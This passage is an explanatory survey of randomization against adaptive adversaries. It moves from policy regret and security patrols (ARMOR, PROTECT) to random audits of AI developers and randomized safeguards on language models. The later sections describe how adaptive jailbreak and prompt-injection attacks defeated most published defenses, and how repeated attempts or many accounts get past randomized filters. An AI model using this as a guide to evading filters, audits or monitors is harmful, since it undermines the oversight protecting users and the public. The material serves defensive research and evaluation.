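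A rule can even have low regret because it makes the alternatives look bad. In an example from *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012), the adversary responds to a particular action by giving every action a loss of 1 in the next round. A rule that always plays this action loses 1 in every round after the first, but any other action would also lose 1 in those rounds on the same losses, so the rule's regret is at most 1.

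### Policy regret

Arora and colleagues propose measuring policy regret instead, which compares the decision-maker's loss with what a fixed action would have lost if the adversary had responded to that action. Let f_t(i_1, …, i_t) be the loss in round t of a decision-maker who has played actions i_1 to i_t. The adversary can choose all these functions before the game, because they can specify a response to every possible history. Policy regret is

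P_T = E[Σ_t f_t(i_1, …, i_t)] − min_a Σ_t f_t(a, …, a).

The second sum in ordinary regret uses f_t(i_1, …, i_{t−1}, a), as if the decision-maker could play a while the adversary still responded to the original actions. Ordinary regret and policy regret are equal if the adversary is oblivious. Against tit-for-tat, always defecting has an ordinary regret of zero and a policy regret of about 4,000.

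### Punishing the first move forever

No rule can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T against every adaptive adversary. To prove this, Arora and colleagues take any action y that the rule plays in round 1 with some probability p > 0. All losses in round 1 are 0. From round 2 on, every action has a loss of 1 if the first move was y, and 0 otherwise.

The rule's expected loss is p(T − 1), and always playing some other action would have lost nothing, so the policy regret is p(T − 1). Ordinary regret is zero because all actions have the same loss in every round.

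Randomizing doesn't solve this problem. In a game with two actions and 10,000 rounds, a deterministic rule has a policy regret of 9,999 against this adversary, and a rule that starts with a fair coin toss still has an expected policy regret of 4,999.5. Adding actions doesn't help, because the adversary can punish every first move except the one the rule was least likely to make. With 100 actions, the expected policy regret is at least 9,899.

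The adversary never needs to see a draw before setting that round's losses, because it can punish the learner for that draw in later rounds. The adaptive offline adversary in paging also penalizes past choices this way. Seeing the losses of all actions does not help the learner, because every action has the same loss.

Arora and colleagues also describe an adversary that defeats Exp3, an algorithm for bandit feedback. In each round, the adversary sets each action's loss to the probability that Exp3 will play it, given the previous rounds. With two actions, if Exp3 plays the first with probability p, its expected loss in that round is p² + (1 − p)², which is at least 1/2. Its expected total loss over 10,000 rounds is therefore at least 5,000.

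A decision-maker who always played A would lose far less, because each loss would lower the probability that the adversary calculates for A and so reduce A's next loss. With the learning rate that gives Exp3 its best bound for 10,000 rounds, its total loss would be about 83. Exp3's policy regret is therefore more than 4,900, even though, on the losses the adversary actually assigned, Exp3's expected loss is at most 167 higher than that of any fixed action.

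### Playing in blocks

Low policy regret is possible if the adversary has limited memory. An adversary has a memory of size m if each round's loss depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. An oblivious adversary has a memory of size 0. Tit-for-tat has a memory of size 1, and so does an adversary who charges a fee for changing actions, as a broker charges a commission when an investor switches stocks.

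Arora and colleagues convert any algorithm with low ordinary regret into one with low policy regret against such adversaries:

1. Divide the T rounds into blocks of τ rounds, where τ is larger than m.
2. At the start of each block, draw an action from the original algorithm and play it for the whole block.
3. At the end of the block, give the algorithm the average loss, as if the block had been a single round.

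Once an action has been played m times in a row, the adversary remembers nothing else, so the losses from then on are the same as if the decision-maker had always played it. Only the first m rounds of each block can differ, by at most 1 each. If the original algorithm has a regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret is therefore at most

τR(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ,

where the last term covers an incomplete final block.

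Longer blocks reduce the second term but increase the first, because the algorithm has fewer chances to learn. If R(J) is of order J^q, the two terms balance when τ is of order T^((1−q)/(2−q)), and the policy regret is of order T^(1/(2−q)). For Exp3, q is 1/2, so the policy regret is of order T^(2/3).

With two actions, 10,000 rounds and a memory of size 1, Exp3 can use 400 blocks of 25 rounds. The bound is then about 833 + 400 = 1,233, or 0.12 per round. Over a million rounds, with longer blocks, the bound falls to about 0.027 per round. Against tit-for-tat, this method learns to cooperate because a block of cooperation has a lower average loss than a block of defection.

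The decision-maker is completely predictable within a block. An adversary with a memory of size 1 could exploit this by assigning a loss of 1 whenever an action is repeated, but this adds nothing to policy regret because any fixed action would incur the same loss. The choice at the start of each block must still be random, for the same reason that the choice in each round of the ordinary game must be.

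### Why the exponent is 2/3

Arora, Dekel and Tewari did not know whether any method could improve on T^(2/3). *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) proved that this rate is unavoidable when the decision-maker has bandit feedback and each change of action adds 1 to its loss. It proved the same for a decision-maker that sees all the losses but faces an adversary with a memory of size 2.

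In the construction for the first case, the losses of both actions follow the same random walk, except that one action is always better by T^(−1/3), or about 0.046 in a game of T = 10,000 rounds. A decision-maker who stays with one action sees only a random walk and learns nothing about which action is better. Each switch gives a little information, but the random steps are so much larger than the gap that finding the better action takes on the order of T^(2/3) switches, or 464. Never finding the better action can add about as much loss as those switches, since 10,000 × 0.046 is also about 464.

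For the second case, the adversary bases each round's loss on the previous two actions and gives both current actions the same loss. The learner therefore gains no more information from seeing both losses than from seeing one.

The weakness of this proof is that its random walk can drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) fixed this in *Bandits with Switching Costs* by using a different random process. In each round, they add fresh noise to the value from an earlier round, which they find by writing the round number in binary and changing its last 1 to a 0. For example, round 180 builds on round 176, which builds on 160, then 128, then 0. In 10,000 rounds, no value is the sum of more than 14 noise terms, so the losses rarely leave the range. Independent noise in each round would also stay within the range, but the decision-maker could average it out by playing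 each action for a long time. With the process they chose, the decision-maker has to switch often to learn anything. By Yao's inequality, they only had to prove the result for deterministic rules against these random losses.

Feng and Loh (2018), in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*, settled the remaining case by showing that a memory of size 1 is enough to force T^(2/3) even when all losses are visible. The best achievable rates, up to logarithmic factors, are therefore:

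| Adversary | All losses visible | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | √T | √T |
| Oblivious, with a charge for switching | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Fixed memory of size 1 or more | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Unlimited memory | T | T |

Follow-the-lazy-leader achieves √T regret in the second row because it rarely changes its action. The table shows only how fast regret grows. For 10,000 rounds, the lower bound of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues is T^(2/3)/40, or about 12, far below the upper bound of 1,233 for blocks of Exp3.

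Randomization is again unnecessary if each action's losses come from a fixed distribution. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give a deterministic rule for bandit feedback with a penalty for each switch. The rule plays each remaining action for a long stretch, then drops those with clearly higher losses. It switches actions only on the order of log log T times, and its regret is barely above order √T.

### When the two kinds of regret conflict

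Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) prove in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that a rule sometimes can't keep both policy regret and ordinary regret low, so low policy regret doesn't guarantee low ordinary regret. In their example, restated in losses, action A has a loss of 1/2 and action B a loss of 0 if the previous two actions were both A. Otherwise, both have a loss of 1.

Always playing A loses about 5,000 in 10,000 rounds, and no rule can do noticeably better. But its ordinary regret is also about 5,000, because B would have had no loss in almost every round. To keep ordinary regret low, a rule must nearly always play B when B has no loss. It then needs two more rounds of A, each with a loss of 1, before it can avoid a loss again. The best such rule repeats A, A, B and loses about 6,667, so its policy regret is about 1,667. (The published proof claims that any rule with low ordinary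 regret loses nearly 1 per round. This pattern is a counterexample to that claim, but not to the theorem.)

This adversary is designed to create the conflict. Arora and colleagues show that the conflict disappears when both players use stable algorithms with low ordinary regret, such as Hedge or Exp3. An algorithm is stable if changing the opponent's last few moves hardly changes the probabilities it assigns to its own actions. Two Hedge players in the prisoner's dilemma both end up defecting, and neither has much policy regret, because the other would have defected anyway.

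Their result covers only what would have happened if a player had changed its last m moves, where m is fixed. Liu and colleagues object that an early move can affect an opponent's behavior for much longer than m rounds, even if every player has a short memory. For example, an opponent might defect whenever either player defected in the previous round. The opponent needs to remember only one round, but after a single defection it keeps responding to its own defections and never cooperates again.

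Liu and colleagues also object to comparing the decision-maker only with fixed actions, since a strategy such as tit-for-tat may do better than any fixed action. Their alternative, repeated policy regret, allows the benchmark to be a strategy that responds to past moves and changes over time. When two players both use tit-for-tat, their ordinary regret grows linearly with T, because each could have gained by defecting if the other had kept cooperating, but their repeated policy regret grows more slowly. Guaranteeing sublinear repeated policy regret in general still requires limits on how much strategies depend on the distant past and how much the benchmark changes.

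Another approach is to limit how strongly the adversary reacts. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) allows unlimited memory but assumes that the total effect of past actions on the losses is at most of order √T. This assumption rules out the adversary who punishes the first move forever. It can also rule out an adversary who adds loss when the learner switches actions, since a single switch can change the loss abruptly.

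### Opponents with a fixed way of responding

If the opponent's way of responding never changes, the decision-maker can learn it and achieve policy regret of order √T over T episodes. Arora (2026) proves this in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* for games whose state changes with both players' moves but is only partly visible to them. For example, someone defending a computer network sees only some of what an attacker does. Each episode is one play of the game, and the opponent's strategy in it depends on the decision-maker's strategies in the last m episodes, including the current one.

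The proof assumes that similar strategies provoke similar responses, and that the observations are enough to distinguish between possible models of the game. The algorithm keeps a set of models that fit the data and picks the strategy with the highest payoff under any of them. It first plays this strategy for m − 1 episodes without recording data, so that the opponent's response can settle. It then records data while playing the strategy for up to 2 episodes, and this limit doubles each time to 4, 8 and so on. If the data contradict the model it used, it stops early and picks a new strategy.

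The algorithm chooses its strategies deterministically, though a strategy may include random moves, such as the fair coin toss in matching pennies.

Arora also proves a lower bound of order √(dT), where d measures the complexity of the possible models. The upper bound depends on d and T in the same way, apart from logarithmic factors and the other features of the game. The lower bound holds even if the opponent always makes the same move and the state is fully visible, because the decision-maker still has to learn which of its own strategies is best.

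## 2007 to 2026: randomized patrols, inspections and audits

Police forces rarely have enough officers to guard everything, and an attacker can watch their patrols for weeks before striking. Researchers model this as a security game. The defender commits to a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each possible placement of its guards. The attacker learns those probabilities and then picks the most rewarding target.

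### One guard and two targets

Suppose one guard protects two targets, worth 2 and 1 to an attacker, who gains a target's value only by striking it while it is unguarded. If the guard always stands at the first target, the attacker strikes the second and gains 1.

If the guard stands at the first target with probability p, the attacker gains 2(1 − p) on average by attacking it and p by attacking the second. The larger of these gains is smallest when they are equal, at p = 2/3, where the attacker gains only 2/3 on average.

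If the guard instead tosses a fair coin, the attacker gains 1 on average from the first target, which is no better for the guard than always guarding that target.

As in matching pennies, randomizing helps only if the attacker can't see the result of the draw. An attacker who sees where the guard is and strikes the other target gains 4/3 on average, which is worse for the defender than always guarding the first target.

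*Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) gives the usual reason for assuming that the attacker knows the probabilities. The defender acts every day and acquires a reputation for a particular mix, while the attacker can watch for as long as necessary before acting. But watching takes effort, and *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) points out that some attackers may not bother, especially if the officers are undercover. In the two-target example, the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains, so by the minimax theorem 2/3 is optimal whether or not the attacker has watched. If the two sides value the targets differently, the best probabilities can depend on what the attacker has seen.

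### ARMOR at Los Angeles airport

Police at Los Angeles International Airport used to set up vehicle checkpoints on the entry roads in a fixed, repeating order. An attacker could therefore predict which checkpoint would be in use on a given day (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010, *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*).

In August 2007 the police began using a program called ARMOR, which Pita, Jain and colleagues describe in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*. It schedules the checkpoints and the patrols with bomb-sniffing dogs inside the terminals. Airport security experts estimated how much an attack on each target would benefit the attacker and harm the defender. According to *AI for Social Impact* (2020), these estimates were ultimately linked to the number of lives at risk. ARMOR computes the best scheduling probabilities, taking several types of attacker into account,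 and uses them to draw a random schedule.

Taylor and colleagues, who include one of ARMOR's developers, reviewed the evidence that ARMOR works. In the game-theoretic model, three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR protected the airport better than six teams placed uniformly at random. Fewer teams can do better when some terminals are worth more to an attacker than others. Suppose one of eight terminals is worth 10 to an attacker and the others 1 each. Six teams placed uniformly leave the valuable terminal unguarded a quarter of the time, so the attacker gains 2.5 on average by attacking it. Three teams can guard it 93 percent of the time and each of the others 30 percent, which reduces the attacker's average gain to about 0.7. The ARMOR comparison assumes that the experts' estimates are right and that attackers respond optimally.

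Laboratory experiments tested the second assumption. Paid volunteers played a game in which they tried to steal gold from pirates, with information about the guards ranging from none to the exact probabilities. ARMOR's strategy did better than uniform randomization in every condition, often by a large margin. However, the volunteers were not terrorists, and the police had not been using uniform randomization before ARMOR.

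The evidence from the airport is much weaker. In January 2009, seven stops at checkpoints turned up firearms and led to five arrests. Taylor and colleagues call these data encouraging but not conclusive. They give no comparable figures from before ARMOR, and nothing indicates that the people with guns were planning an attack. A larger budget had also let the police run several checkpoints a day instead of one, so any increase in arrests might not have been due to randomization. Police officials and outside security experts praised the system, but nobody measured how many attackers it deterred.

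Attacks are too rare for a count of them to show whether a new schedule works. An airport that suffers one attack every ten years on average has a 37 percent chance of no attacks in a given decade, even if the schedule has no effect. Turning the system off on random days would make a better experiment, but Taylor and colleagues consider this impractical at best and unethical at worst. The police continued to use ARMOR for ten years after their internal evaluations.

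### PROTECT in the port of Boston

The US Coast Guard has used a related system to schedule its patrols in Boston since April 2011. *PROTECT* (Shieh, An and colleagues, 2012) divides the port into nine patrol areas and chooses among routes that start and end at the base. Longer stops at a target improve the chance of catching an attacker but leave less time for other areas.

PROTECT does not assume that attackers always pick the best target. If G_i is the average gain from attacking target i, the model's attacker chooses it with probability proportional to

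e^(λG_i).

This has the same form as Hedge's rule, with λ in place of the learning rate, so a higher λ means a more rational attacker. Shieh and colleagues set λ to 1.5 after consulting Coast Guard experts.

Such a model can help or hurt a defender. In the two-target example with λ = 1.5, guarding the first target 74 percent of the time instead of 67 percent lowers the attacker's average gain from 0.667 to 0.648. But an attacker who always picks the best target would then gain 0.74. In simulations based on Boston, throughout the range of λ that the experts considered realistic, PROTECT's strategy did better than one designed for a perfectly rational attacker.

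The Coast Guard also compared patrols before and after it adopted PROTECT. Before, boats went out far more often on one day of the week than on another, and they did not consistently visit the most valuable targets more than others. Under PROTECT, the weekly pattern disappeared and boats visited the valuable targets often throughout the week. This is good evidence that the patrols became harder to predict and better matched to the targets.

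There is little evidence that the randomized patrols prevented attacks. A Coast Guard team that plays the part of terrorists judged that deterrence had improved, but Shieh and colleagues publish no figures from its assessment. Crews also reported more illicit activity without any additional boats, but they had received better guidance on how to patrol at the same time, and more reports can mean more vigilance as well as more crime. There was no comparison with a port that kept its old schedule.

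A random schedule can also look like a mistake. One user noticed that PROTECT had scheduled no patrols at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in a 60-day test and asked whether the program was broken. If each of 60 patrols starts at a random hour, each hour has about an 8 percent chance of never being chosen, so on average about two of the 24 hours will have no patrols. A planner who filled such gaps by hand would make the schedule more predictable.

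PROTECT later spread to New York, Los Angeles and other ports, according to *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016). The same research program also ran controlled field experiments on the Los Angeles Metro with patrols partly meant to deter fare evasion. Fare evasion is common enough to count, but fare evaders may respond to patrols differently from terrorists.

### Checking a random sample

An inspector who has time to check only some of a company's records faces a similar problem. Suppose there are N records, D of them contain violations, and the inspector checks n records chosen at random. The probability that the sample includes at least one violation is

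1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 1,000 records, 20 violations and a sample of 100, each violation has a 90 percent chance of escaping. All 20 escape with a probability of about 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent, so the inspector finds at least one with a probability of about 88 percent.

| Records checked out of 1,000 | 1 violation | 5 violations | 20 violations |
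|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 50 | 5% | 23% | 65% |
| 100 | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 200 | 20% | 67% | 99% |

If the company knows in advance which 100 records the inspector will check, it can keep all 20 violations in the other 900, and the probability that the inspector finds one falls to zero.

Random sampling works much better against widespread violations than against a single serious one. The formula also holds only if the inspector recognizes every violation in the sample. An inspector who recognizes only half of them has about a 64 percent chance of catching the company in the example, roughly the same chance as an inspector who recognizes every violation and checks 50 records.

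When some violations would do more harm than others, the inspector should weight the draw toward them, as in the security game.

The date of an inspection matters when a company can suspend a violation and resume it later. If inspectors visit on one random day of the year, they have about a 25 percent chance of arriving during a violation that lasts 90 days. But if the rules allow exactly one visit per calendar year, the company is safe from the day after the visit until January. Inspectors can avoid this by making a separate random draw every day, with a 1 in 365 chance of a visit. They still make one visit a year on average, and the company can't use the date of the last visit to predict the next.

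The same calculation applies to computing hardware. Suppose inspectors want to know whether a data center is using 1 percent of its chips for a prohibited purpose. A random sample of 300 chips would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the misused chips, whether the data center has 10,000 chips or 100,000. But inspectors can learn little from a chip's current task about what it was doing last week. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, which inspectors could later retrieve and check against the developer's records.

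### Audits and inspections of AI developers

Of the three US states with laws on the most advanced AI models, only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The state's governor signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. New York dropped a similar requirement after months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

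The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers of very large models with annual revenues above $500 million. Each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. From 2028, each must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has met the law's requirements for that plan and related disclosures. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

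The developer arranges the audit, so it knows when the audit will happen. The audit clause does not require unannounced visits or random samples. But it gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need and requires them to follow generally accepted auditing standards, so they could choose records at random. Random selection would make it hard to hide violations in records that the developer can't alter, but it would be less effective against conduct that the developer can suspend until the auditors leave.

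Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, part of the EU AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose AI model if the developer has not supplied enough information, or to investigate serious risks, for example after an alert from a panel of scientists. This power took effect on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. The evaluations have no fixed schedule, so developers can't know years ahead when one will come, but they get notice because the request for access must give reasons and a deadline.

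The detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allow it to require a developer to switch off any logging that would record how the Commission uses the model. The developer would know that an evaluation was under way but could not use those logs to see which questions the evaluators were asking, which could make the tests harder to predict. The rules on access do not require evaluators to choose the questions at random. Article 60 of the AI Act does provide for unannounced inspections when companies test high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions.

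Evaluators who work inside a company don't need to announce a visit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such evaluators in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment. In October, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, received offices at Anthropic and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question.

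OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. In November it signed agreements with METR and three other organizations. One of them, Apollo Research, has a team of six and four months to assess four specified claims, including one about whether training rewarded models for subverting safeguards. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

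All of these arrangements are voluntary. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* objects that the companies still have considerable control over which risks outsiders investigate and what they can see. The consulting firm Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, already runs a joint business group with the company.

A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* argues that six people can't audit a leading AI company because they will have time to review only a small part of its work. How much this limits the audit depends on how they choose what to review. If they reviewed a random tenth of the relevant records, they would have about the same 88 percent chance of finding at least one of 20 violations. That calculation would not apply if Anthropic steered them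 toward particular records.

Random selection also makes confidentiality harder to protect, because any record might be drawn. Anthropic keeps customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture off limits to METR. Companies have legitimate reasons for such exceptions, but evaluators can't find violations in records they aren't allowed to sample.

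## 2018 to 2026: fixed and randomized safeguards on AI models

Companies put filters around AI models to block harmful requests and answers. Such a filter is usually a classifier, a program that labels each input, here as "allow" or "block". Attackers can rephrase a request, see at once whether it gets through, and try again. Researchers have disputed since about 2018 whether leaving part of a classifier's decision to chance makes it safer against such attackers. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers.

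### A filter and an attacker as a game

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. A classifier's adversarial risk is the share of inputs it gets wrong when an attacker makes the most damaging permitted change to each one:

η = E[max_{x′} P(the label of x′ is not y)].

Here E averages over inputs x with correct label y, and x′ ranges over every altered version of x the attacker can make. If the classifier is randomized, P is the probability over its random draw. The attacker knows the probabilities but picks x′ before the draw.

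Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, give a small example, restated here for filters. Suppose every request has a position on a line. Half of all requests are harmless and lie at 0. The rest are harmful, with a quarter at −1 and a quarter at 1. An attacker can move any request by up to 1, including harmless ones that it wants the filter to block. The left filter blocks everything below −1/2, and the right filter blocks everything above 1/2. The table shows the probability of a mistake under the best attack:

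| Request | Share of requests | Left filter | Right filter | Fair coin between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, at −1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless, at 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Harmful, at 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial risk | | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |

Under attack, either filter used alone gets every request wrong. The left filter, for example, misses harmful requests at 1 even without an attack. The attacker can move harmful requests at −1 to 0, where the filter allows them, and move harmless requests to −1, where it blocks them. If a coin toss selects the filter, the attacker has to guess whether to move a harmless request left or right, and succeeds only half the time.

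Meunier and colleagues prove that a version of the minimax theorem holds for such games, even with infinitely many classifiers and attacks. They also show that randomizing can't lower the risk when there is no attacker.

### When mixing helps

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, work out exactly when choosing between two classifiers at random is better than using one. Let η₁ and η₂ be their adversarial risks, and let D be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier but can't fool both with the same change. Mixing helps if and only if

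D > |η₁ − η₂|.

The best mixture is then a fair coin toss, with a risk of (η₁ + η₂ − D)/2. In the example on the line, both risks are 1 and D is 1/2, which gives 3/4. With risks of 0.4 and 0.5 and D = 0.2, the coin toss lowers the risk to 0.35. If D is only 0.05, the coin toss has a risk of 0.425, so it is safer to use the better classifier alone, with its risk of 0.4. In practice it is hard to make D large, because a change that fools one classifier often fools others too. Mixing two classifiers with equal risk can at most halve that risk.

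A defender may also do better with a filter that isn't in the mixture. In the example on the line, a filter that allows everything gets half of the requests wrong, compared with three quarters for the coin toss. This filter is useless in practice, but it illustrates a general result. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) shows that for any randomized classifier with two labels, some deterministic classifier does at least as well under attack.

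Against an attacker who can find the best version of a request, some fixed filter has no more risk than any given randomized one. Suppose the randomized filter blocks input x with probability b(x). To make a fixed filter, draw a threshold t uniformly between 0 and 1 before any requests arrive, and block x exactly when b(x) is above t. An attacker with a harmful request looks for the version with the smallest b(x). The randomized filter allows that version with probability 1 − b(x). The fixed filter allows it when t is at least b(x), which has the same probability. The same reasoning applies to harmless requests that the attacker wants blocked. Averaged over all thresholds, the fixed filters therefore have the same risk as the randomized one, and at least one of them must be no worse than the average.

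This doesn't contradict the theorem that an adversary can make any deterministic rule lose every round. In that game, the adversary works out what the rule will do and then decides which action is correct. Here each request is already harmful or harmless, and the attacker can only disguise it.

With three or more labels, randomizing can beat every fixed classifier. Suppose a program sorts pictures into cats, dogs and foxes, all equally common, and an attacker can make any picture look halfway between its own animal and either of the others. A fixed classifier has to pick one label for each kind of halfway picture, so it can protect at most one animal. If it labels both kinds of cat mixture "cat", for example, the attacker can disguise every dog and every fox. The attacker can therefore make any fixed classifier mislabel at least 2/3 of the pictures. A classifier that tosses a coin between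 the two possible labels mislabels 1/2 on average. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) uses graph theory to study such cases, which earlier work had largely neglected.

### Attackers who pay for each attempt

The result for two labels assumes that attacks carry no penalty, so it does not rule out a need for randomness in most safeguards, which only allow or block. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) prove that for every fixed classifier, some mixture of two classifiers does better against an attacker who incurs a penalty for altering inputs. The penalty can represent a limit on the number of attempts or the risk of detection.

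Suppose an attacker gains 1 from a successful attack and loses 0.6 on each attempt, whether or not it succeeds. If a fixed filter has a known gap, the attacker nets 0.4 by exploiting that gap. If a coin toss selects between two filters with different gaps, an attempt succeeds half the time and the attacker loses 0.1 on average, so a rational attacker gives up.

Pinot and colleagues build their mixture by adding a second classifier that is the best reply to the optimal attack on the first. In one of their illustrations, an attacker succeeds on 8 inputs against an ordinary classifier, 7 against a classifier taught with examples of attacks (adversarial training), and an average of 6.5 against the mixture.

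They also tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Under attack, their mixture labeled 55 percent of the pictures correctly, compared with 42 percent for a single adversarially trained classifier. But in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that the usual testing method made randomized mixtures look more secure than they were. With a better method, they found such mixtures more vulnerable than ordinary adversarially trained classifiers.

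That failure is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that a better mixture exists but not that a particular training method finds it. Dbouk and Shanbhag then developed their own training method, and report that its mixtures are about as robust as strong fixed classifiers. The mixtures need less computation because they run only one of their classifiers on each input.

### Why early randomized defenses looked safe

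Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had found a similar problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Automated tests usually search for adversarial examples by following the classifier's gradient, which measures how small changes to the input affect the output. A defense can make the gradient useless without removing any of the classifier's mistakes. The researchers examined nine defenses from a leading machine learning conference, found that seven relied on this effect, and showed that attackers can get around such defenses.

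Randomness can hide mistakes in this way because the test gets a different gradient each time. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues therefore asked how much of the protection in three well-known defenses came from the randomness itself (*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, 2023). Each defense adds random noise to a picture before classifying it. The researchers made fixed versions by reusing the same noise for every picture.

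One defense takes a majority vote over 100 noisy copies, and its fixed version needed only about five copies to do as well. In another, the fixed and randomized versions performed almost identically. The third labeled 88 percent of pictures correctly under attack with fresh noise and 67 percent with fixed noise. Alternating between two noise patterns raised the latter figure to 83 percent, and with three patterns the difference disappeared.

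In these tests, the defenses needed little or no randomness against the attacks used, but stronger attacks might exploit the fixed noise. The majority-vote defense has a mathematical guarantee that no longer holds if the attacker knows the noise, so Lucas and colleagues found it odd that this knowledge hardly helped the attacker in their experiments. They recommend avoiding randomness where possible, and publishing a fixed version of any defense that uses it so that others can test it properly.

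### Three hundred attempts

Lucas and colleagues also point out that randomness rewards persistence. Suppose a randomized filter stops 99 percent of attempts, each independently of the others. The probability that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99^N.

If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of getting past a randomized safeguard, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 percent for 10 attempts, 50 percent for 69 and 95 percent for 300. The attacker needs no skill, because sending the same request again is enough.

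A fixed filter always gives the same answer to the same request, so repetition gains nothing. But attackers can also vary their requests, and once one gets through, it will keep getting through. Suppose a fixed filter has gaps that let through a random 1 percent of the different requests an attacker might try. Over 10,000 attempts, it compares with the randomized filter as follows:

| Filter | What the attacker does | Chance of at least one success | Average number of successes |
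|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized | Sends any requests | Almost 100% | 100 |
| Fixed | Repeats one request | 1% | 100 |
| Fixed | Varies the request until one works, then repeats it | Almost 100% | About 9,900 |

Which filter is better depends on the harm. The randomized filter limits the total damage when each success does a little, as with spam. It offers no protection against an attacker who needs only one success, such as one set of dangerous instructions, and can try 10,000 times. Lucas and colleagues consider only this second kind of attacker, and assume that attempts are safe and take little effort.

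The calculation also overstates how well the randomized filter works, because it gives every request the same 1 percent chance of getting through. A real filter is more likely to miss some requests than others, so a patient attacker can look for the ones most likely to get through.

### Tests of safeguards on language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the best comparison of weak and strong attacks on language-model safeguards. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer meant to prevent. A prompt injection is text, for example in an email the model reads, that makes the model act against its user's wishes.

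The developers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. They had typically tested their defenses with fixed lists of known attacks, or with general attack programs not designed for the particular defense. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense and used much more computing power, and these attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses.

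| Type of defense | Number tested | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | 3 | Over 95% |
| Training on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | 4 | 71% for one, over 90% for the others |
| Checks that rely on hidden information | 2 | 95% for one, every tested case for the other |

Two of the defenses that used extra instructions had let through as few as 1 percent of the attacks on a fixed list. The reported failure rate of one trained model rose from 2 percent to 96 percent. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition in which more than 500 human participants defeated every defense they faced. On a selected set of tasks, the participants together succeeded every time, while an automated attack succeeded 69 percent of the time.

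A fixed list of attacks does not adapt to the decision-maker's rule, so a low failure rate against it is weak evidence of how a defense will perform against an opponent who has studied the rule. Defenses with hidden information are especially relevant to randomization, which also depends on a secret. One of them failed 95 percent of the time when the attacker knew its full design and 76 percent of the time when the attacker knew nothing about how it worked, so secrecy helped but did not stop most attacks.

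Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave attackers ample resources, so the success rates don't measure how difficult or expensive the attacks were. They also warn against using these rates to rank the defenses, which were tested on different tasks. They didn't compare fixed and randomized versions of the same defense, so their results can't show whether randomizing would have helped. They still recommend filters as part of a defense, because filters stop unsophisticated attacks. But filters strict enough to catch the successful attacks would also block many more harmless requests.

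### What randomness needs

A randomized filter is useful only if its draws, and the seed that generates them, stay secret.

Limiting the number of attempts lowers an attacker's chance of success. If the filter stops 99 percent of attempts, someone with five attempts has about a 5 percent chance of getting through. But an attacker with 60 accounts gets 300 attempts, which brings the chance back to 95 percent, so the limit has to apply to each person rather than each account.

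Penalties can work even without a fixed limit. Suppose the provider permanently excludes an attacker after a blocked request with probability 10 percent. The attacker's chance of succeeding before being excluded is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1),

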